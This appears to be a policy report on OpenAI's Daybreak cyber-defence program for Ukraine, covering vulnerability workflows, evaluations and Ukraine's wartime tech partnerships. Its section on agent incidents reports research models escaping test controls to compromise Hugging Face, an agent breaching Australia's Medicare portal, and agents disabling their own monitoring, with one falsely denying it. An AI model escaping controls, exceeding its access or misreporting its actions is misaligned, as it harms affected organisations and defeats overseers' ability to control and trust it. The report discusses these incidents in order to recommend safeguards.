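The guides for organizations explain how to remove a wrongly configured project, but not how much warning a customer gets before OpenAI suspends access, or how to appeal. A Ukrainian team could lose the tools during an attack because of a mistake, so the ministry would have good reason to ask for a named contact and a notice period. OpenAI also retires models. GPT-5.5-Cyber, fully released in June 2026, will stop working with customers' own software on 1 February 2027.

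### The billion-dollar commitment

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the $1 billion program for defenders at a meeting of 300 security leaders on 3 September, according to Axios. The program provides discounts and help rather than cash, so a water company can't use it to hire an engineer or replace an old server.

The cost to OpenAI may be well below $1 billion. OpenAI sets the price of its own models and has not explained how it values the discounts. In one passage of the announcement, OpenAI promises $1 billion for access, training, support and partnerships combined, but in another it promises $1 billion in subsidized access alone.

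The six-month target averages about $5.5 million a day. That is ambitious for short-staffed organizations, because they have to pass the checks, learn the tools and deal with whatever the models find. The deadline probably also encourages organizations to adopt OpenAI's products quickly.

In the United States, where the program starts, OpenAI also gives priority to nonprofits and to the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software. Demand could be large, since OpenAI held a meeting the same week that drew utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia. Together, those utilities serve more than half of the American population.

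OpenAI has not announced a share of the money for other countries. If Ukraine's free access comes from this program, Ukrainian teams will draw on the same money as thousands of American utilities and councils.

### What each level would mean for Ukraine

The reports that name GPT-5.6 Sol do not show which level of Daybreak access Ukraine has, because the model is available to the public and at both levels. Blue is still the more likely starting level.

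With Blue, the State Cyber Protection Centre could rank its backlog of vulnerabilities and check whether proposed patches work, and the ministry could review Diia's code. Blue also covers most of CERT-UA's daily work. The team could use it to analyze the malware in a phishing email or investigate a break-in, including the log sorting that Kushneruk wants.

Blue's main gap is that, according to SiliconANGLE, it does not support testing whether attackers can exploit a newly found flaw. The model can read the code and estimate how serious the flaw is, but a team with far more flaws than it can repair would want firmer evidence. Red lets the team build an exploit in a closed test environment. If the exploit works, the repair becomes a top priority.

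Red would also let Ukrainian specialists imitate a full attack on a power company's network, with the company's permission. The SBU is an obvious candidate because it already tests critical facilities, but it does so covertly, and OpenAI requires explicit authorization. It is unclear whether a legal power to test a facility without warning its staff would count as authorization.

There is no public evidence that any Ukrainian team has Red access, let alone the separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. It is also unclear whether the Ukrainian offer switched to GPT-6 Sol once Blue users could use that model with fewer refusals. Switching would be an easy improvement if OpenAI's free access covers GPT-6 Sol.

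### Project Glasswing

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, responded to the same problem by not releasing its model to the public. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and argued that the model's hacking ability made a general release too dangerous. It gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar.

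Anyone can apply for Daybreak access, and the public can use the general models with stricter safeguards. InternetUA, citing the BBC, contrasted Anthropic's tight limits with OpenAI's decision to let some European companies and British banks use its most advanced cyber models.

A short list lets the company examine each member closely and leaves fewer accounts for a spy to steal. If the members make widely used software, their patches also protect people who never use the model, such as staff at a Ukrainian hospital that runs a Glasswing member's operating system. But nobody on such a list is likely to examine a Ukrainian state register or a program written for one regional power company, so the people responsible for that software need access themselves.

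At least a few unauthorized parties got into Mythos despite its short access list, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai*, a copy of a report in The Verge. Daybreak has many more members and therefore more accounts to protect, but a thief who took over a Blue user's account would gain less dangerous abilities.

The two companies' approaches to access have since become more similar. In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). OpenAI now requires even organizations on Red to get specific approval before using GPT-6 Cyber.

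## How a team finds and fixes a flaw, and how well the tools work

An approved team still has to turn a model's list of suspected flaws into repaired software, and people do most of that work. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in June 2026, it argued that AI had made fixing flaws harder than finding them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. An invented example shows which steps take the most time.

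### An invented example: a hospital's patient records

Suppose a regional hospital in Ukraine runs a patient-record system that a local company wrote fifteen years ago. Every ward uses the system, the laboratory sends results to it, and patients book appointments through a connected web page. The hospital has two IT workers, and a specialist from a national team with Daybreak access has agreed to help them. The hospital, its staff and all the numbers are fictional.

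The director first signs a document that names the system, the people who may test it, the dates and anything they must leave alone. Testing without this document would break Daybreak's terms. If the software company still owns the code, it also has to agree. If the company has closed, someone has to find out who has the latest copy of the code.

The team then builds a copy of the system on separate machines and fills it with fictional patients, so no real patient's record leaves the hospital. The copy connects only to the model, not to the hospital's network. Old programs often have passwords written into the code, so the specialist removes them before the model reads anything.

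Overnight the model produces 200 reports of possible flaws. Many overlap, because one careless piece of code can lead to a dozen reports. Some describe faults that nobody could reach in practice. The team merges the duplicates and ranks the rest by who could reach each flaw and how much harm it could do. A fault in the public booking page that exposes medical histories goes to the top, while one that only a logged-in administrator could trigger goes near the bottom. Sixty reports look serious enough to test.

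The team tests the suspected flaws on the copy. It only needs to show that a flaw occurs, for example that the program gives a fictional patient's file to someone who should not see it. Thirty turn out to be real, and five are urgent. A team with only Blue access might have to judge some by reading the code.

The model drafts patches for the five urgent flaws, and the specialist reads each one. The team then tests each patch on the copy to check that the flaw is gone and everything else still works. As part of this check, a nurse admits a fictional patient, orders a blood test and prints a prescription. One patch fixes its flaw but stops laboratory results from arriving, so the specialist rewrites it.

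Someone who did not write the patches approves them, and the wards agree on a night when the system can be shut down. Staff make a backup, switch to paper forms for a few hours, install the patches and repeat the tests on the live system. If something fails, they restore the old version.

| Step | Result | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Getting permission and the code | A signed document | 10 |
| Building the copy | A working test system | 40 |
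| Running the model | 200 reports | 5 |
| Merging and ranking the reports | 60 worth testing | 50 |
| Testing them on the copy | 30 real flaws, 5 of them urgent | 60 |
| Writing, reviewing and testing urgent patches | 5 patches | 40 |
| Approving and installing them | 5 flaws repaired | 20 |
| **Total** | | **225** |

Running the model takes about 2% of the staff time. If the three people can spare a combined 20 hours a week, the whole job takes eleven weeks, although a sensible team would repair the worst flaw as soon as they confirmed it. At the end of the eleven weeks, the other 25 real flaws still need repair.

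A faster model would save this hospital almost no time. If a model produced twice as many reports of the same quality, the team would spend another 110 hours sorting and testing them. Fewer false alarms would help much more, and so would a model that did some of the sorting and testing itself.

### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI has tried to automate most of these steps on its own systems and calls the result Defense Factory. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, AI agents list the company's systems, search them for flaws and try to reproduce each suspected flaw in a temporary test environment. They then identify the team that owns the software, prepare a patch and test it. People review important changes and check the repairs after installation.

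The project grew out of an emergency effort in which more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The agents marked 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% on running software. After that testing, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, and OpenAI later had to undo 0.53% of the fixes.

At OpenAI's rate, merging duplicates automatically would remove 74 of the fictional hospital's 200 reports and save about 18 hours. Automatic testing could save more. But OpenAI found that setting up test environments limited how much its agents could check, so it started with a few services it could run repeatedly. The hospital would still need its 40 hours to build a copy of its old system, and perhaps more if nobody remembers how the parts connect.

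Some of the findings outside the 19.5% were duplicates, and in other cases the test could not run properly because the environment lacked something the software needed, so the figure does not mean that four findings in five were false.

These figures come from OpenAI, which sells the models, and it gives percentages without the totals behind them. OpenAI can also use its tools more easily than most customers, because it has the source code and employs many of the people who wrote it. Even so, its follow-up checks found that some fixes had been added to the code but had not reached every machine that needed them. A power company with equipment at dozens of sites should expect a wider gap between fixing the code and updating every machine.

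OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* proposes an initial six-week period in which managers pause less important projects, put an executive in charge and dedicate engineers to the work. Urgent repairs continue throughout. The playbook cites Ramp, an American financial technology company, which fixed about 100 issues in six days. AI agents found and patched the flaws, and people reviewed the changes. Ramp has many software engineers, but a Ukrainian hospital with two IT workers has few projects to pause and nobody to reassign.

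### What comparable users have achieved

European public bodies are a better guide to what Ukraine might get. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in the EU's shared software. OpenAI says all four are fixed, so at least part of the evidence for its success comes from the company itself.

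ENISA also worked with CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, on a larger review of 27 software projects, using models from several companies, including OpenAI. Zorz reports that the people who maintain the software assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. This is encouraging because the maintainers had no obvious reason to overstate the models' accuracy. The rate is not directly comparable to the 19.5% of findings that OpenAI's agents reproduced, because OpenAI counted findings before anyone had removed duplicates and false alarms, while the maintainers probably saw a list that reviewers had already cleaned up. It is impossible to tell how much work that cleaning took without knowing how many findings the models first produced.

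Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, has given the most useful account of how this work is done. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and the more specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber to find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on network equipment from the Latvian company MikroTik. Researchers built an isolated lab of MikroTik machines and chose which areas to examine. An agent then created and restored machines, compared software versions and wrote scripts to check suspected flaws.

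The researchers confirmed every suspected flaw on a real RouterOS system, ran control tests that should find nothing if the explanation is right, and repeated the work on a clean machine. CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) says the models greatly sped up the analysis. But people spent the most effort on preparing information about RouterOS, designing the laboratory, choosing what to investigate, and checking and documenting the results. The hours in the invented hospital example follow much the same pattern.

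Successful attacks using two of the flaws began by 2 September, a day before MikroTik released the patches, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH*. Someone else had therefore discovered or learned of those two flaws. Publishing the patches also helped outsiders work out what the flaws were, so CERT Polska announced its findings earlier than planned and left out the details attackers would need.

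MikroTik then had to persuade its customers to update. For the first time, it sent a notification to the phones of people who had its app. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* reports that a scan on 5 September found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices whose remote-login service was reachable from the internet. The scan did not check how many were vulnerable. Every owner of an affected device had to install the update, which can take a long time. In an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*).

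The evidence from American water utilities is much weaker and comes only from OpenAI, which supplied the tools. OpenAI says that teams reviewed code and settings, confirmed findings, wrote patches and checked the fixes while the water systems kept running. It does not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they repaired. Its account does suggest that such work is possible without cutting off people's water, which matters to Ukrainian operators.

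None of these accounts mentions a comparison group. CERT Polska's researchers might have found some of the six flaws without AI, and ENISA might have found its four with older tools, though more slowly. Ukraine could run a better test fairly cheaply, because the State Cyber Protection Centre already has figures for flaws and repairs at the organizations it scans. It could give Daybreak's help first to a randomly chosen half of them and compare the two halves' repairs after three months.

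Zorz wrote in November that Ukraine's digital ministry "uses" Daybreak. This is the best sign so far that some Ukrainian access is active, but the article reports no results from Ukraine.

### When finding gets ahead of fixing

A project by OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits shows how quickly reports of flaws can pile up. The project helps maintainers of open-source software, and it began from the idea that finding flaws does not protect anyone by itself. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers check the model's findings before passing them on.

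In the project's running count, Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them (23%) into their software, and another 213 have a proposed fix waiting for a decision. The remaining 1,357 are at an earlier stage, though some may need no repair, because the total includes reports that reviewers closed.

Better vulnerability reports can still add to maintainers' work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, used to receive many worthless AI-written reports. These largely disappeared after curl stopped paying for bug reports, but the total number of reports still rose, and the share that were real vulnerabilities rose above its 2024 level. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, expects this "avalanche" to overload maintainers even more, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software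 maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

In July, ENISA (2026) advised organizations to move resources from discovering flaws to deciding which ones matter and repairing them faster. Ukraine has a backlog of repairs, so an engineer provided for free might help it more than another free scan.

### How much better the newest models are

In June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch concluded that the jump in exploit-writing was real.

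Its conclusion about finding flaws was less certain. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from Mythos, which had just reached companies in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits, so the companies were suddenly searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

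Curl's developers had already searched its code with several AI tools before Mythos found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. But curl's developers and the internet company Cloudflare both noticed that it raised few false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this reduction in false alarms may be the main practical gain, since a model that writes good exploits can check whether a suspected flaw is real. In the hospital example, checking suspected flaws took far more hours than finding them.

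Finding flaws was already cheap before Mythos. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest between automated systems. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that the seven teams found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code within four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A Ukrainian team would learn much more from knowing the cost of repairing one flaw in a live hospital system, but nobody seems to have measured it.

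The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the models' ability to attack. The institute's paper, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports a large improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos finished the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever finished it. The journalist Quinn pointed out that the institute could not determine whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

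That result is already out of date, because by early December OpenAI models had passed the institute's hardest hacking test in about five hours, according to Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models could probably do more.

These tests show how quickly a defender may need to act, but they only indirectly measure how well a model defends. Just one test in Epoch's collection was explicitly about defense, and in it models had to write rules for detecting intruders.

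There is even less independent evidence on AI-written patches. Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by the time CERT-EU wrote about it. Acceptance by a maintainer is a reasonable test of a patch, because the maintainer has to deal with any problems it causes. But the count leaves out rejected patches, and it does not show whether the accepted ones caused trouble later or how human patches would have compared. OpenAI's rate of undone fixes is low, but its engineers were patching software they knew well.

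### What repairing software does not stop

An attacker with an employee's password can log in without using any flaw, as probably happened at Kyivstar. Two-step login and limits on what each account can reach would do more against this kind of break-in than searching the code again for flaws.

According to CERT-UA's figures, deceptive email is an even larger problem in Ukraine. A patch sometimes limits the damage after someone opens a harmful file, but it can't stop an accountant from typing a password into a convincing copy of the company's login page.

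Insiders are even harder to catch because they already have permission to use the system. If a hospital clerk copies patient files for money, the record system may be working as designed, so a search for vulnerabilities would find nothing wrong. A model that analyzes the system's logs might still detect that the clerk opened 3,000 files in one night.

Some equipment also has to keep running with a known flaw. Restarting a controller in a substation may mean cutting power to a district, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner. In these cases the operator has to make the flaw harder to reach. CERT Polska advised MikroTik owners who could not update immediately to switch off the exposed services or allow access only from trusted management networks. It called these measures temporary, but a power station may need to keep them in place until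 next summer's maintenance.

Access to strong AI models did not make the EU immune to cyberattacks. Several EU institutions already had Daybreak agreements when attackers using AI hit the EU in October. Some of the EU's digital tools were still offline on 19 November, according to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). However, one successful attack is little evidence of how many others the repairs prevented.

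ENISA argues that the basics of security matter more than ever now that attackers and defenders both have AI. For a small Ukrainian hospital, those basics are working backups, two-step login and a list of the machines it owns, and it could put much of this in place without Daybreak.

### When the agent causes the incident

In July 2026, OpenAI research models escaped the controls around a test and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the models used exposed login details and combined several vulnerabilities to move between connected systems. A defender would give an agent much the same skills to test a network.

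A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That is few relative to the amount of work the agents do, but it includes only cases OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. On 20 October the company described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled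 their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

A power company should therefore follow OpenAI's advice and give an agent only a copy of its control software. If the company wants it to read logs from the live network, a one-way link can send copies out without letting any commands in. The Hugging Face case is also a good reason to keep working passwords and keys off the test machines, since an escaped agent can use any login details it finds.

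In a hospital, an agent can find flaws in the software without seeing real patients' records, and it should never be able to change those records. Sorting security warnings is harder to arrange because the agent has to see live information. It could recommend disconnecting a suspicious computer, but a staff member should decide, because the computer might be running the monitors in intensive care.

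Both organizations should record the agent's actions on a machine that the agent can't alter, and give someone on duty the means to cut its connection at once. A person should install every patch. These limits slow the work, and a team under attack will be tempted to drop them. OpenAI started with small batches and human review, and it decided separately how much work its agents could do and how much they could change. A Ukrainian team could likewise let an agent examine more and more code without ever giving it access to the live system.

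Ukraine would also need to hear about accidents quickly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but that future ones may not be. Ukraine is not an EU member, so it would be safer to set a reporting deadline in its own agreement with OpenAI. Australia waited about three months to hear, and in that time a Ukrainian power company could easily mistake an AI agent's break-in for a Russian one.

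## Ukraine's other wartime agreements with technology companies

By the time OpenAI made its offer, Ukraine had been receiving help from Western technology companies for four and a half years. By February 2024, at least eighteen American firms were directly supporting Ukraine's civilian needs or war effort, according to *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025).

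Much of this help began without a contract. Fedorov, then digital minister, sent more than 4,000 requests to companies, governments and other organizations in the first month of the invasion. Four days after the invasion began, the government let its agencies skip the usual purchasing rules when necessary. *Building the digital front line* (Schroeder, 2025), which draws on interviews with executives at the companies involved, found that most of the early support came without payment from Ukraine or a request from an allied government. Some of the arrangements are still gifts, but foreign governments now pay for others, and several now serve the armed forces directly.

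### Donated security services

A donated security service is one that a company normally sells but provides for free, such as software that detects intruders or specialists who investigate a break-in. The best-known example is Microsoft's help on the first day of the invasion.

Hours before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, Microsoft's analysts found new malware that erased data on Ukrainian computers, and named it FoxBlade. Li, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that Microsoft warned Ukraine's cyber authority immediately and within three hours wrote signatures, which let security software recognize and block the malware. That night the White House put Microsoft in touch with cyber officials in Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries. The response was fast, but the Slovak security company ESET had already seen the malware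 on hundreds of Ukrainian machines, and signatures can't restore erased files.

Microsoft could spot the attack early because so many Ukrainian offices ran its software. Brooks's *What America Learned from Cyber War in Ukraine* notes that Microsoft opened an office in Kyiv in 2003 and Google did so in 2006, both for ordinary business reasons. In November 2022 Microsoft promised free support through 2023 and, by its own estimate, valued its help since the invasion at more than $400 million. A large part of that was cloud hosting, so the security help alone was worth much less.

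Google expanded Project Shield, its free protection against denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. More than 150 Ukrainian websites were using it by early March 2022, according to Google. Many belonged to news organizations. ECFR's *Ukraine one year on* lists the expansion among Google's contributions, together with air-raid alerts for phones.

In September 2022 Google also bought Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins and had tracked hackers in Ukraine since at least 2014. A month later the hacking group Sandworm, which had been inside a Ukrainian power company's systems since at least June, tripped the circuit breakers at a substation and cut off electricity while Russian missiles were hitting the grid. It then erased data on the company's office computers. Mandiant did not prevent the blackout, but it helped with the response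 and in November 2023 published an analysis that other power companies could use to look for the same methods in their own networks.

Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, gave its services to Ukrainian government bodies and telecoms companies for free. It also moved customers' encryption keys out of its Ukrainian data centers, so that soldiers who captured one could not use the keys to read encrypted traffic.

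Cisco donated network switches that its engineers had developed to keep substations synchronized when the GPS signal disappears. Substations' clocks must match exactly for operators to manage the grid properly, and many substations get the time from GPS satellites, whose signals Russia jams. A US official found room for the first shipment on a cargo flight to Poland. The switches continued by train, and engineers from Ukrenergo, the grid operator, installed them. Schroeder uses the project as an example of help that a company could hardly have delivered without a government, because it required getting physical goods into a war zone.

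It is difficult to tell how much this help achieved. Dozens of company representatives told Schroeder they struggled to find out whether their help had worked. Ukrainian agencies sometimes sent the same request to several companies, hoping one would answer, so some firms prepared help that nobody needed. The large cyber disaster that many expected in 2022 did not happen, but Brooks partly credits Russian overconfidence and poor preparation, and the skill of Ukraine's own specialists.

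### From company gifts to government money

In 2022 a group of American security executives led by Gregory Rattray founded the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), a nonprofit that brought security and technology companies together to coordinate their aid to Ukraine and reduce duplication. By May 2024 it had arranged $20–30 million of technology help, according to one of its representatives.

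In 2024, CDAC and Columbia University published a method for measuring results. It uses concrete measures where they exist and otherwise asks people to rate the likely effect on a scale. Such ratings are weak evidence, especially from people who received something for free, but few others had tried to measure the effect.

CDAC's work has since slowed. Ukrainian requests became more specific, many companies now deal with Ukrainian agencies directly, and neither CDAC nor its members had enough money. Companies repeatedly told Schroeder that they could not support Ukraine forever without government help.

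Governments have taken over part of the cost. Britain began funding this work early, and industry experts praised its Foreign Office for spending aid money flexibly. In December 2023, eleven countries set up the Tallinn Mechanism to coordinate civilian cyber aid to Ukraine. It had raised about $210 million by the end of 2024 and used it for hardware and software, incident response, satellite communications and training for officials. Some of this money buys products from companies that donated them in 2022.

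A separate group, the IT Coalition, led by Estonia and Luxembourg, supports Ukraine's armed forces. By May 2025 it had raised €1.1 billion in money and equipment, about five times the Tallinn Mechanism's total. The United States was only an observer, although most of the companies the coalition wanted to work with are American.

Daybreak returns to the earlier method, in which a company donates its tools and announces the donation. Ukraine gets the tools sooner this way than through a fund shared by eleven governments. But a fund's donors can keep paying after one company loses interest, and the fund can buy from a competitor.

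### State data in foreign clouds

In cloud hosting, a company stores a customer's data and runs the customer's programs on its own computers, often in another country. Until February 2022, Ukrainian law barred government bodies from using cloud services. Microsoft had nevertheless signed a memorandum with the digital ministry in 2020 that included $500 million of investment and two data centers in Ukraine. Parliament lifted the ban only days before the invasion, when the state's data was already safest abroad.

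Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, moved Ukrainian state data into its cloud. On the day of the invasion, its head of government work, Liam Maxwell, met Ukraine's ambassador in London, and they listed the state's most critical data, including the population, land and tax registers. Amazon then flew rugged, suitcase-sized storage boxes from Dublin to Kraków, and drivers took them into Ukraine. Specialists there copied the data onto the boxes and sent them back for Amazon to upload. By the end of the year, Amazon had moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) and put its spending on Ukraine at $75 million. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its operations to Amazon's cloud in less than 45 days.

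The transfer allowed the state to keep working even though Russia attacked data centers in the first weeks of the war and hit a government data center with one of its early cruise missiles. Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare also took in Ukrainian data.

Storing copies of data abroad does not keep hackers out of the systems people use every day. In December 2024 attackers disabled the justice ministry's registers, and for weeks many Ukrainians could not register a property sale or a new company. The ministry took about a month to restore all the registers.

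The data is civilian, but a government that can still collect taxes and pay salaries can also keep fighting. A 2025 University of Copenhagen study argues that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX kept Ukraine's digital infrastructure running and so preserved the country's ability to wage war. A Daybreak team that protects a tax register could have the same effect.

### Starlink

Starlink, a service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, provides internet through satellites and small dishes on the ground. It keeps working when a missile cuts the cables or power to a mobile tower.

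On 26 February 2022, Fedorov asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink service. Musk replied within twelve hours that the service was on, and a truckload of terminals arrived two days later. The exchange became famous as diplomacy by tweet, but SpaceX had already been working with Ukraine for several weeks and was waiting for the government's permission. "They tweeted at Elon and so we turned it on," said its president, Gwynne Shotwell. Similar preparation may well have preceded OpenAI's announcement in New York.

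SpaceX, governments and other donors have shared the cost of Starlink in Ukraine. The US aid agency USAID helped supply 5,000 terminals in April 2022. By that autumn Ukraine had about 20,000, and governments and other donors had paid at least part of the price of 85% of them, according to SpaceX figures that CNN obtained. They had paid for only about 30% of the internet service, and SpaceX covered most of the rest. SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the bill, which the company expected to reach almost $400 million over the next twelve months. The Pentagon signed a contract in June 2023. Poland has also paid a large share, about $50 million a year according to its foreign minister in March 2025.

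Hospitals, power companies and village councils use Starlink, as do drone crews at the front. SpaceX has at times limited military use near the fighting. Since early 2026, only terminals on an approved list have worked in Ukraine, a restriction meant to stop Russian troops from using terminals they had obtained. Starlink also supports a commercial service in Ukraine: in November 2025, Kyivstar began offering its customers text messaging through the satellites, without a dish.

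### Data analysis for the military

Military data-analysis software combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and reports from soldiers so officers can see what is happening and choose targets. Palantir, an American company that grew by selling data software to intelligence agencies and armies, is the best-known foreign supplier. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022.

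Palantir has claimed that its software is responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting. Bienvenue and colleagues caution that there is little independent evidence for this, and Palantir profits from the reputation. Ukraine also has its own system, Delta, which started as a digital map of the battlefield and is now used across most of the armed forces, from front-line soldiers to senior commanders. Bienvenue and colleagues think Ukraine developed it partly to keep control of such an important system.

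Some of Palantir's work is civilian. In March 2024, the company signed an agreement with Ukraine's economy ministry in London (Mukhina, 2026, *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*). The partnership was meant to help officials decide which mined land to clear first.

The newer work is much closer to combat. In May 2026 Fedorov, by then defense minister, described a system for analyzing Russian air attacks in detail and tools for handling large amounts of intelligence, according to Зеркало.az, citing The Moscow Times. Ukraine also uses Palantir's technology to plan long-range precision strikes inside Russia. In *Як Palantir перетворила дані з полів боїв в Україні на "мозок*, Шевченко (2026) examines these strikes and a CNN report on the company's role in the drone war.

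In January 2026 Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on Palantir's software. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes it as a secure environment where Ukrainian defense companies train and test their algorithms. For example, a company that wants an interceptor drone to recognize Russian attack drones needs thousands of real images of them, taken from different angles and in bad weather. It can use the state's collection inside the Dataroom instead of gathering its own.

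More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by 11 June. Ukraine vets them first, but EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) found that the public announcements do not specify the commercial terms or who has which rights to the data. The Daybreak agreement is also vague about who may keep Ukrainian material.

Ukraine has also begun to use its battlefield data in deals with allies. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to twelve British defense companies could train AI through a platform called Avengers Labs. Ukraine gets British AI technology in return. The companies must work inside Ukraine's protected system, and the data does not leave it.

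Denmark may be the next partner. Компьютерное Обозрение reported that the two countries' defense ministers signed a letter of intent on AI and data in November. The letter is only a promise to work on a fuller agreement. Урядовий кур'єр's *Початок стратегічної співпраці в сегменті штучного інтелекту* (2026) reported that Denmark was also joining the Avengers platform.

The defense ministry runs this work, but some of its people came from civilian roles. Danylo Tsvok held the government's top civilian AI post before he took over the ministry's new Defense Artificial Intelligence Center, which opened in March 2026 with financial support from the British defense ministry. He told AP (2026) that AI was a matter of Ukraine's survival and could automate parts of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The digital ministry had moved into military work much earlier with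 eVorog, a Telegram chatbot through which civilians report Russian troop movements.

Other companies supply Ukraine with more specialized tools or complete weapons. Clearview AI's facial recognition has helped Ukraine identify Russian soldiers, including dead ones. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded Perennial Autonomy, previously called Swift Beat, which develops drones that use AI. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) lists it among the key companies. OpenAI's announcement does not cover facial recognition or weapons.

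### AI models for public services

The digital ministry's own AI projects help citizens deal with the state. In September 2025 it launched Diia.AI, an assistant on the Diia portal. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant finds the right service and can complete the request. The first service it offered was income certificates, so someone who needs one for a bank loan can ask for it in a chat instead of searching the portal for a form.

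The assistant was built on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, so a Ukrainian state service already used a Google model a year before the Daybreak announcement. In late 2025, the ministry also agreed to work with ElevenLabs, a company known for AI voices, on public services that people can speak to.

The ministry's larger project is a national language model, which should handle Ukrainian, including legal and official vocabulary, better than foreign models do. Kyivstar, the mobile operator that hackers shut down in 2023, is leading the development. In December 2025 the partners chose to build on Google's Gemma, an open-weight model that Ukraine can download, train further on Ukrainian texts and run on its own computers. Google can't switch off that copy, as it could Ukraine's access to Gemini. But Ukraine still depends on a foreign company for the original model, and would have to start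 from another one if Google stopped releasing new versions.

Shevchenko interviewed the ministry's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, in June 2026 about the model, the future of Diia and why Ukraine can't be cautious in developing AI. His hurry is understandable in a country at war, but it carries risks. For example, a thief who takes over a citizen's account could use an assistant that requests documents to obtain that citizen's records.

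Ukraine also wants to run such models on computers in the country. In October 2026 digital minister Oksana Ferchuk announced plans for a large "sovereign" AI data center, meaning one under Ukraine's control, with money from private investors (NV's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026)). The economy ministry has signed a separate memorandum on AI infrastructure with Kyivstar and its parent company VEON, according to Міністерство економіки України's *Україна робить крок до створення суверенної AI-інфраструктури*. In 2022 the government quickly moved its data abroad because Russian missiles could reach it in Ukraine, and they still can. A large data center would need strong air defenses or copies of its most important systems abroad, and probably both.

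### The arrangements compared

| Supplier | What it supplies | Ukrainian partner | Who pays | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Threat warnings, cloud hosting | State bodies, companies | Microsoft, at least through 2023 | Mostly civilian | Later terms unclear |
| Google, with Mandiant | Website protection, investigation of break-ins | Websites, infrastructure operators | Google for website protection; otherwise unclear | Mostly civilian | Began in 2022; current scale unclear |
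| Amazon Web Services | Cloud hosting | Ministries, universities, banks | Amazon at first | Civilian | Main transfer in 2022 |
| Cloudflare | Website and network protection | State bodies, telecoms companies | Cloudflare at first | Civilian | Later terms unclear |
| CDAC members | Security software, information on attackers | State bodies, operators | Mostly the companies | Mostly civilian | Slowed by 2024 |
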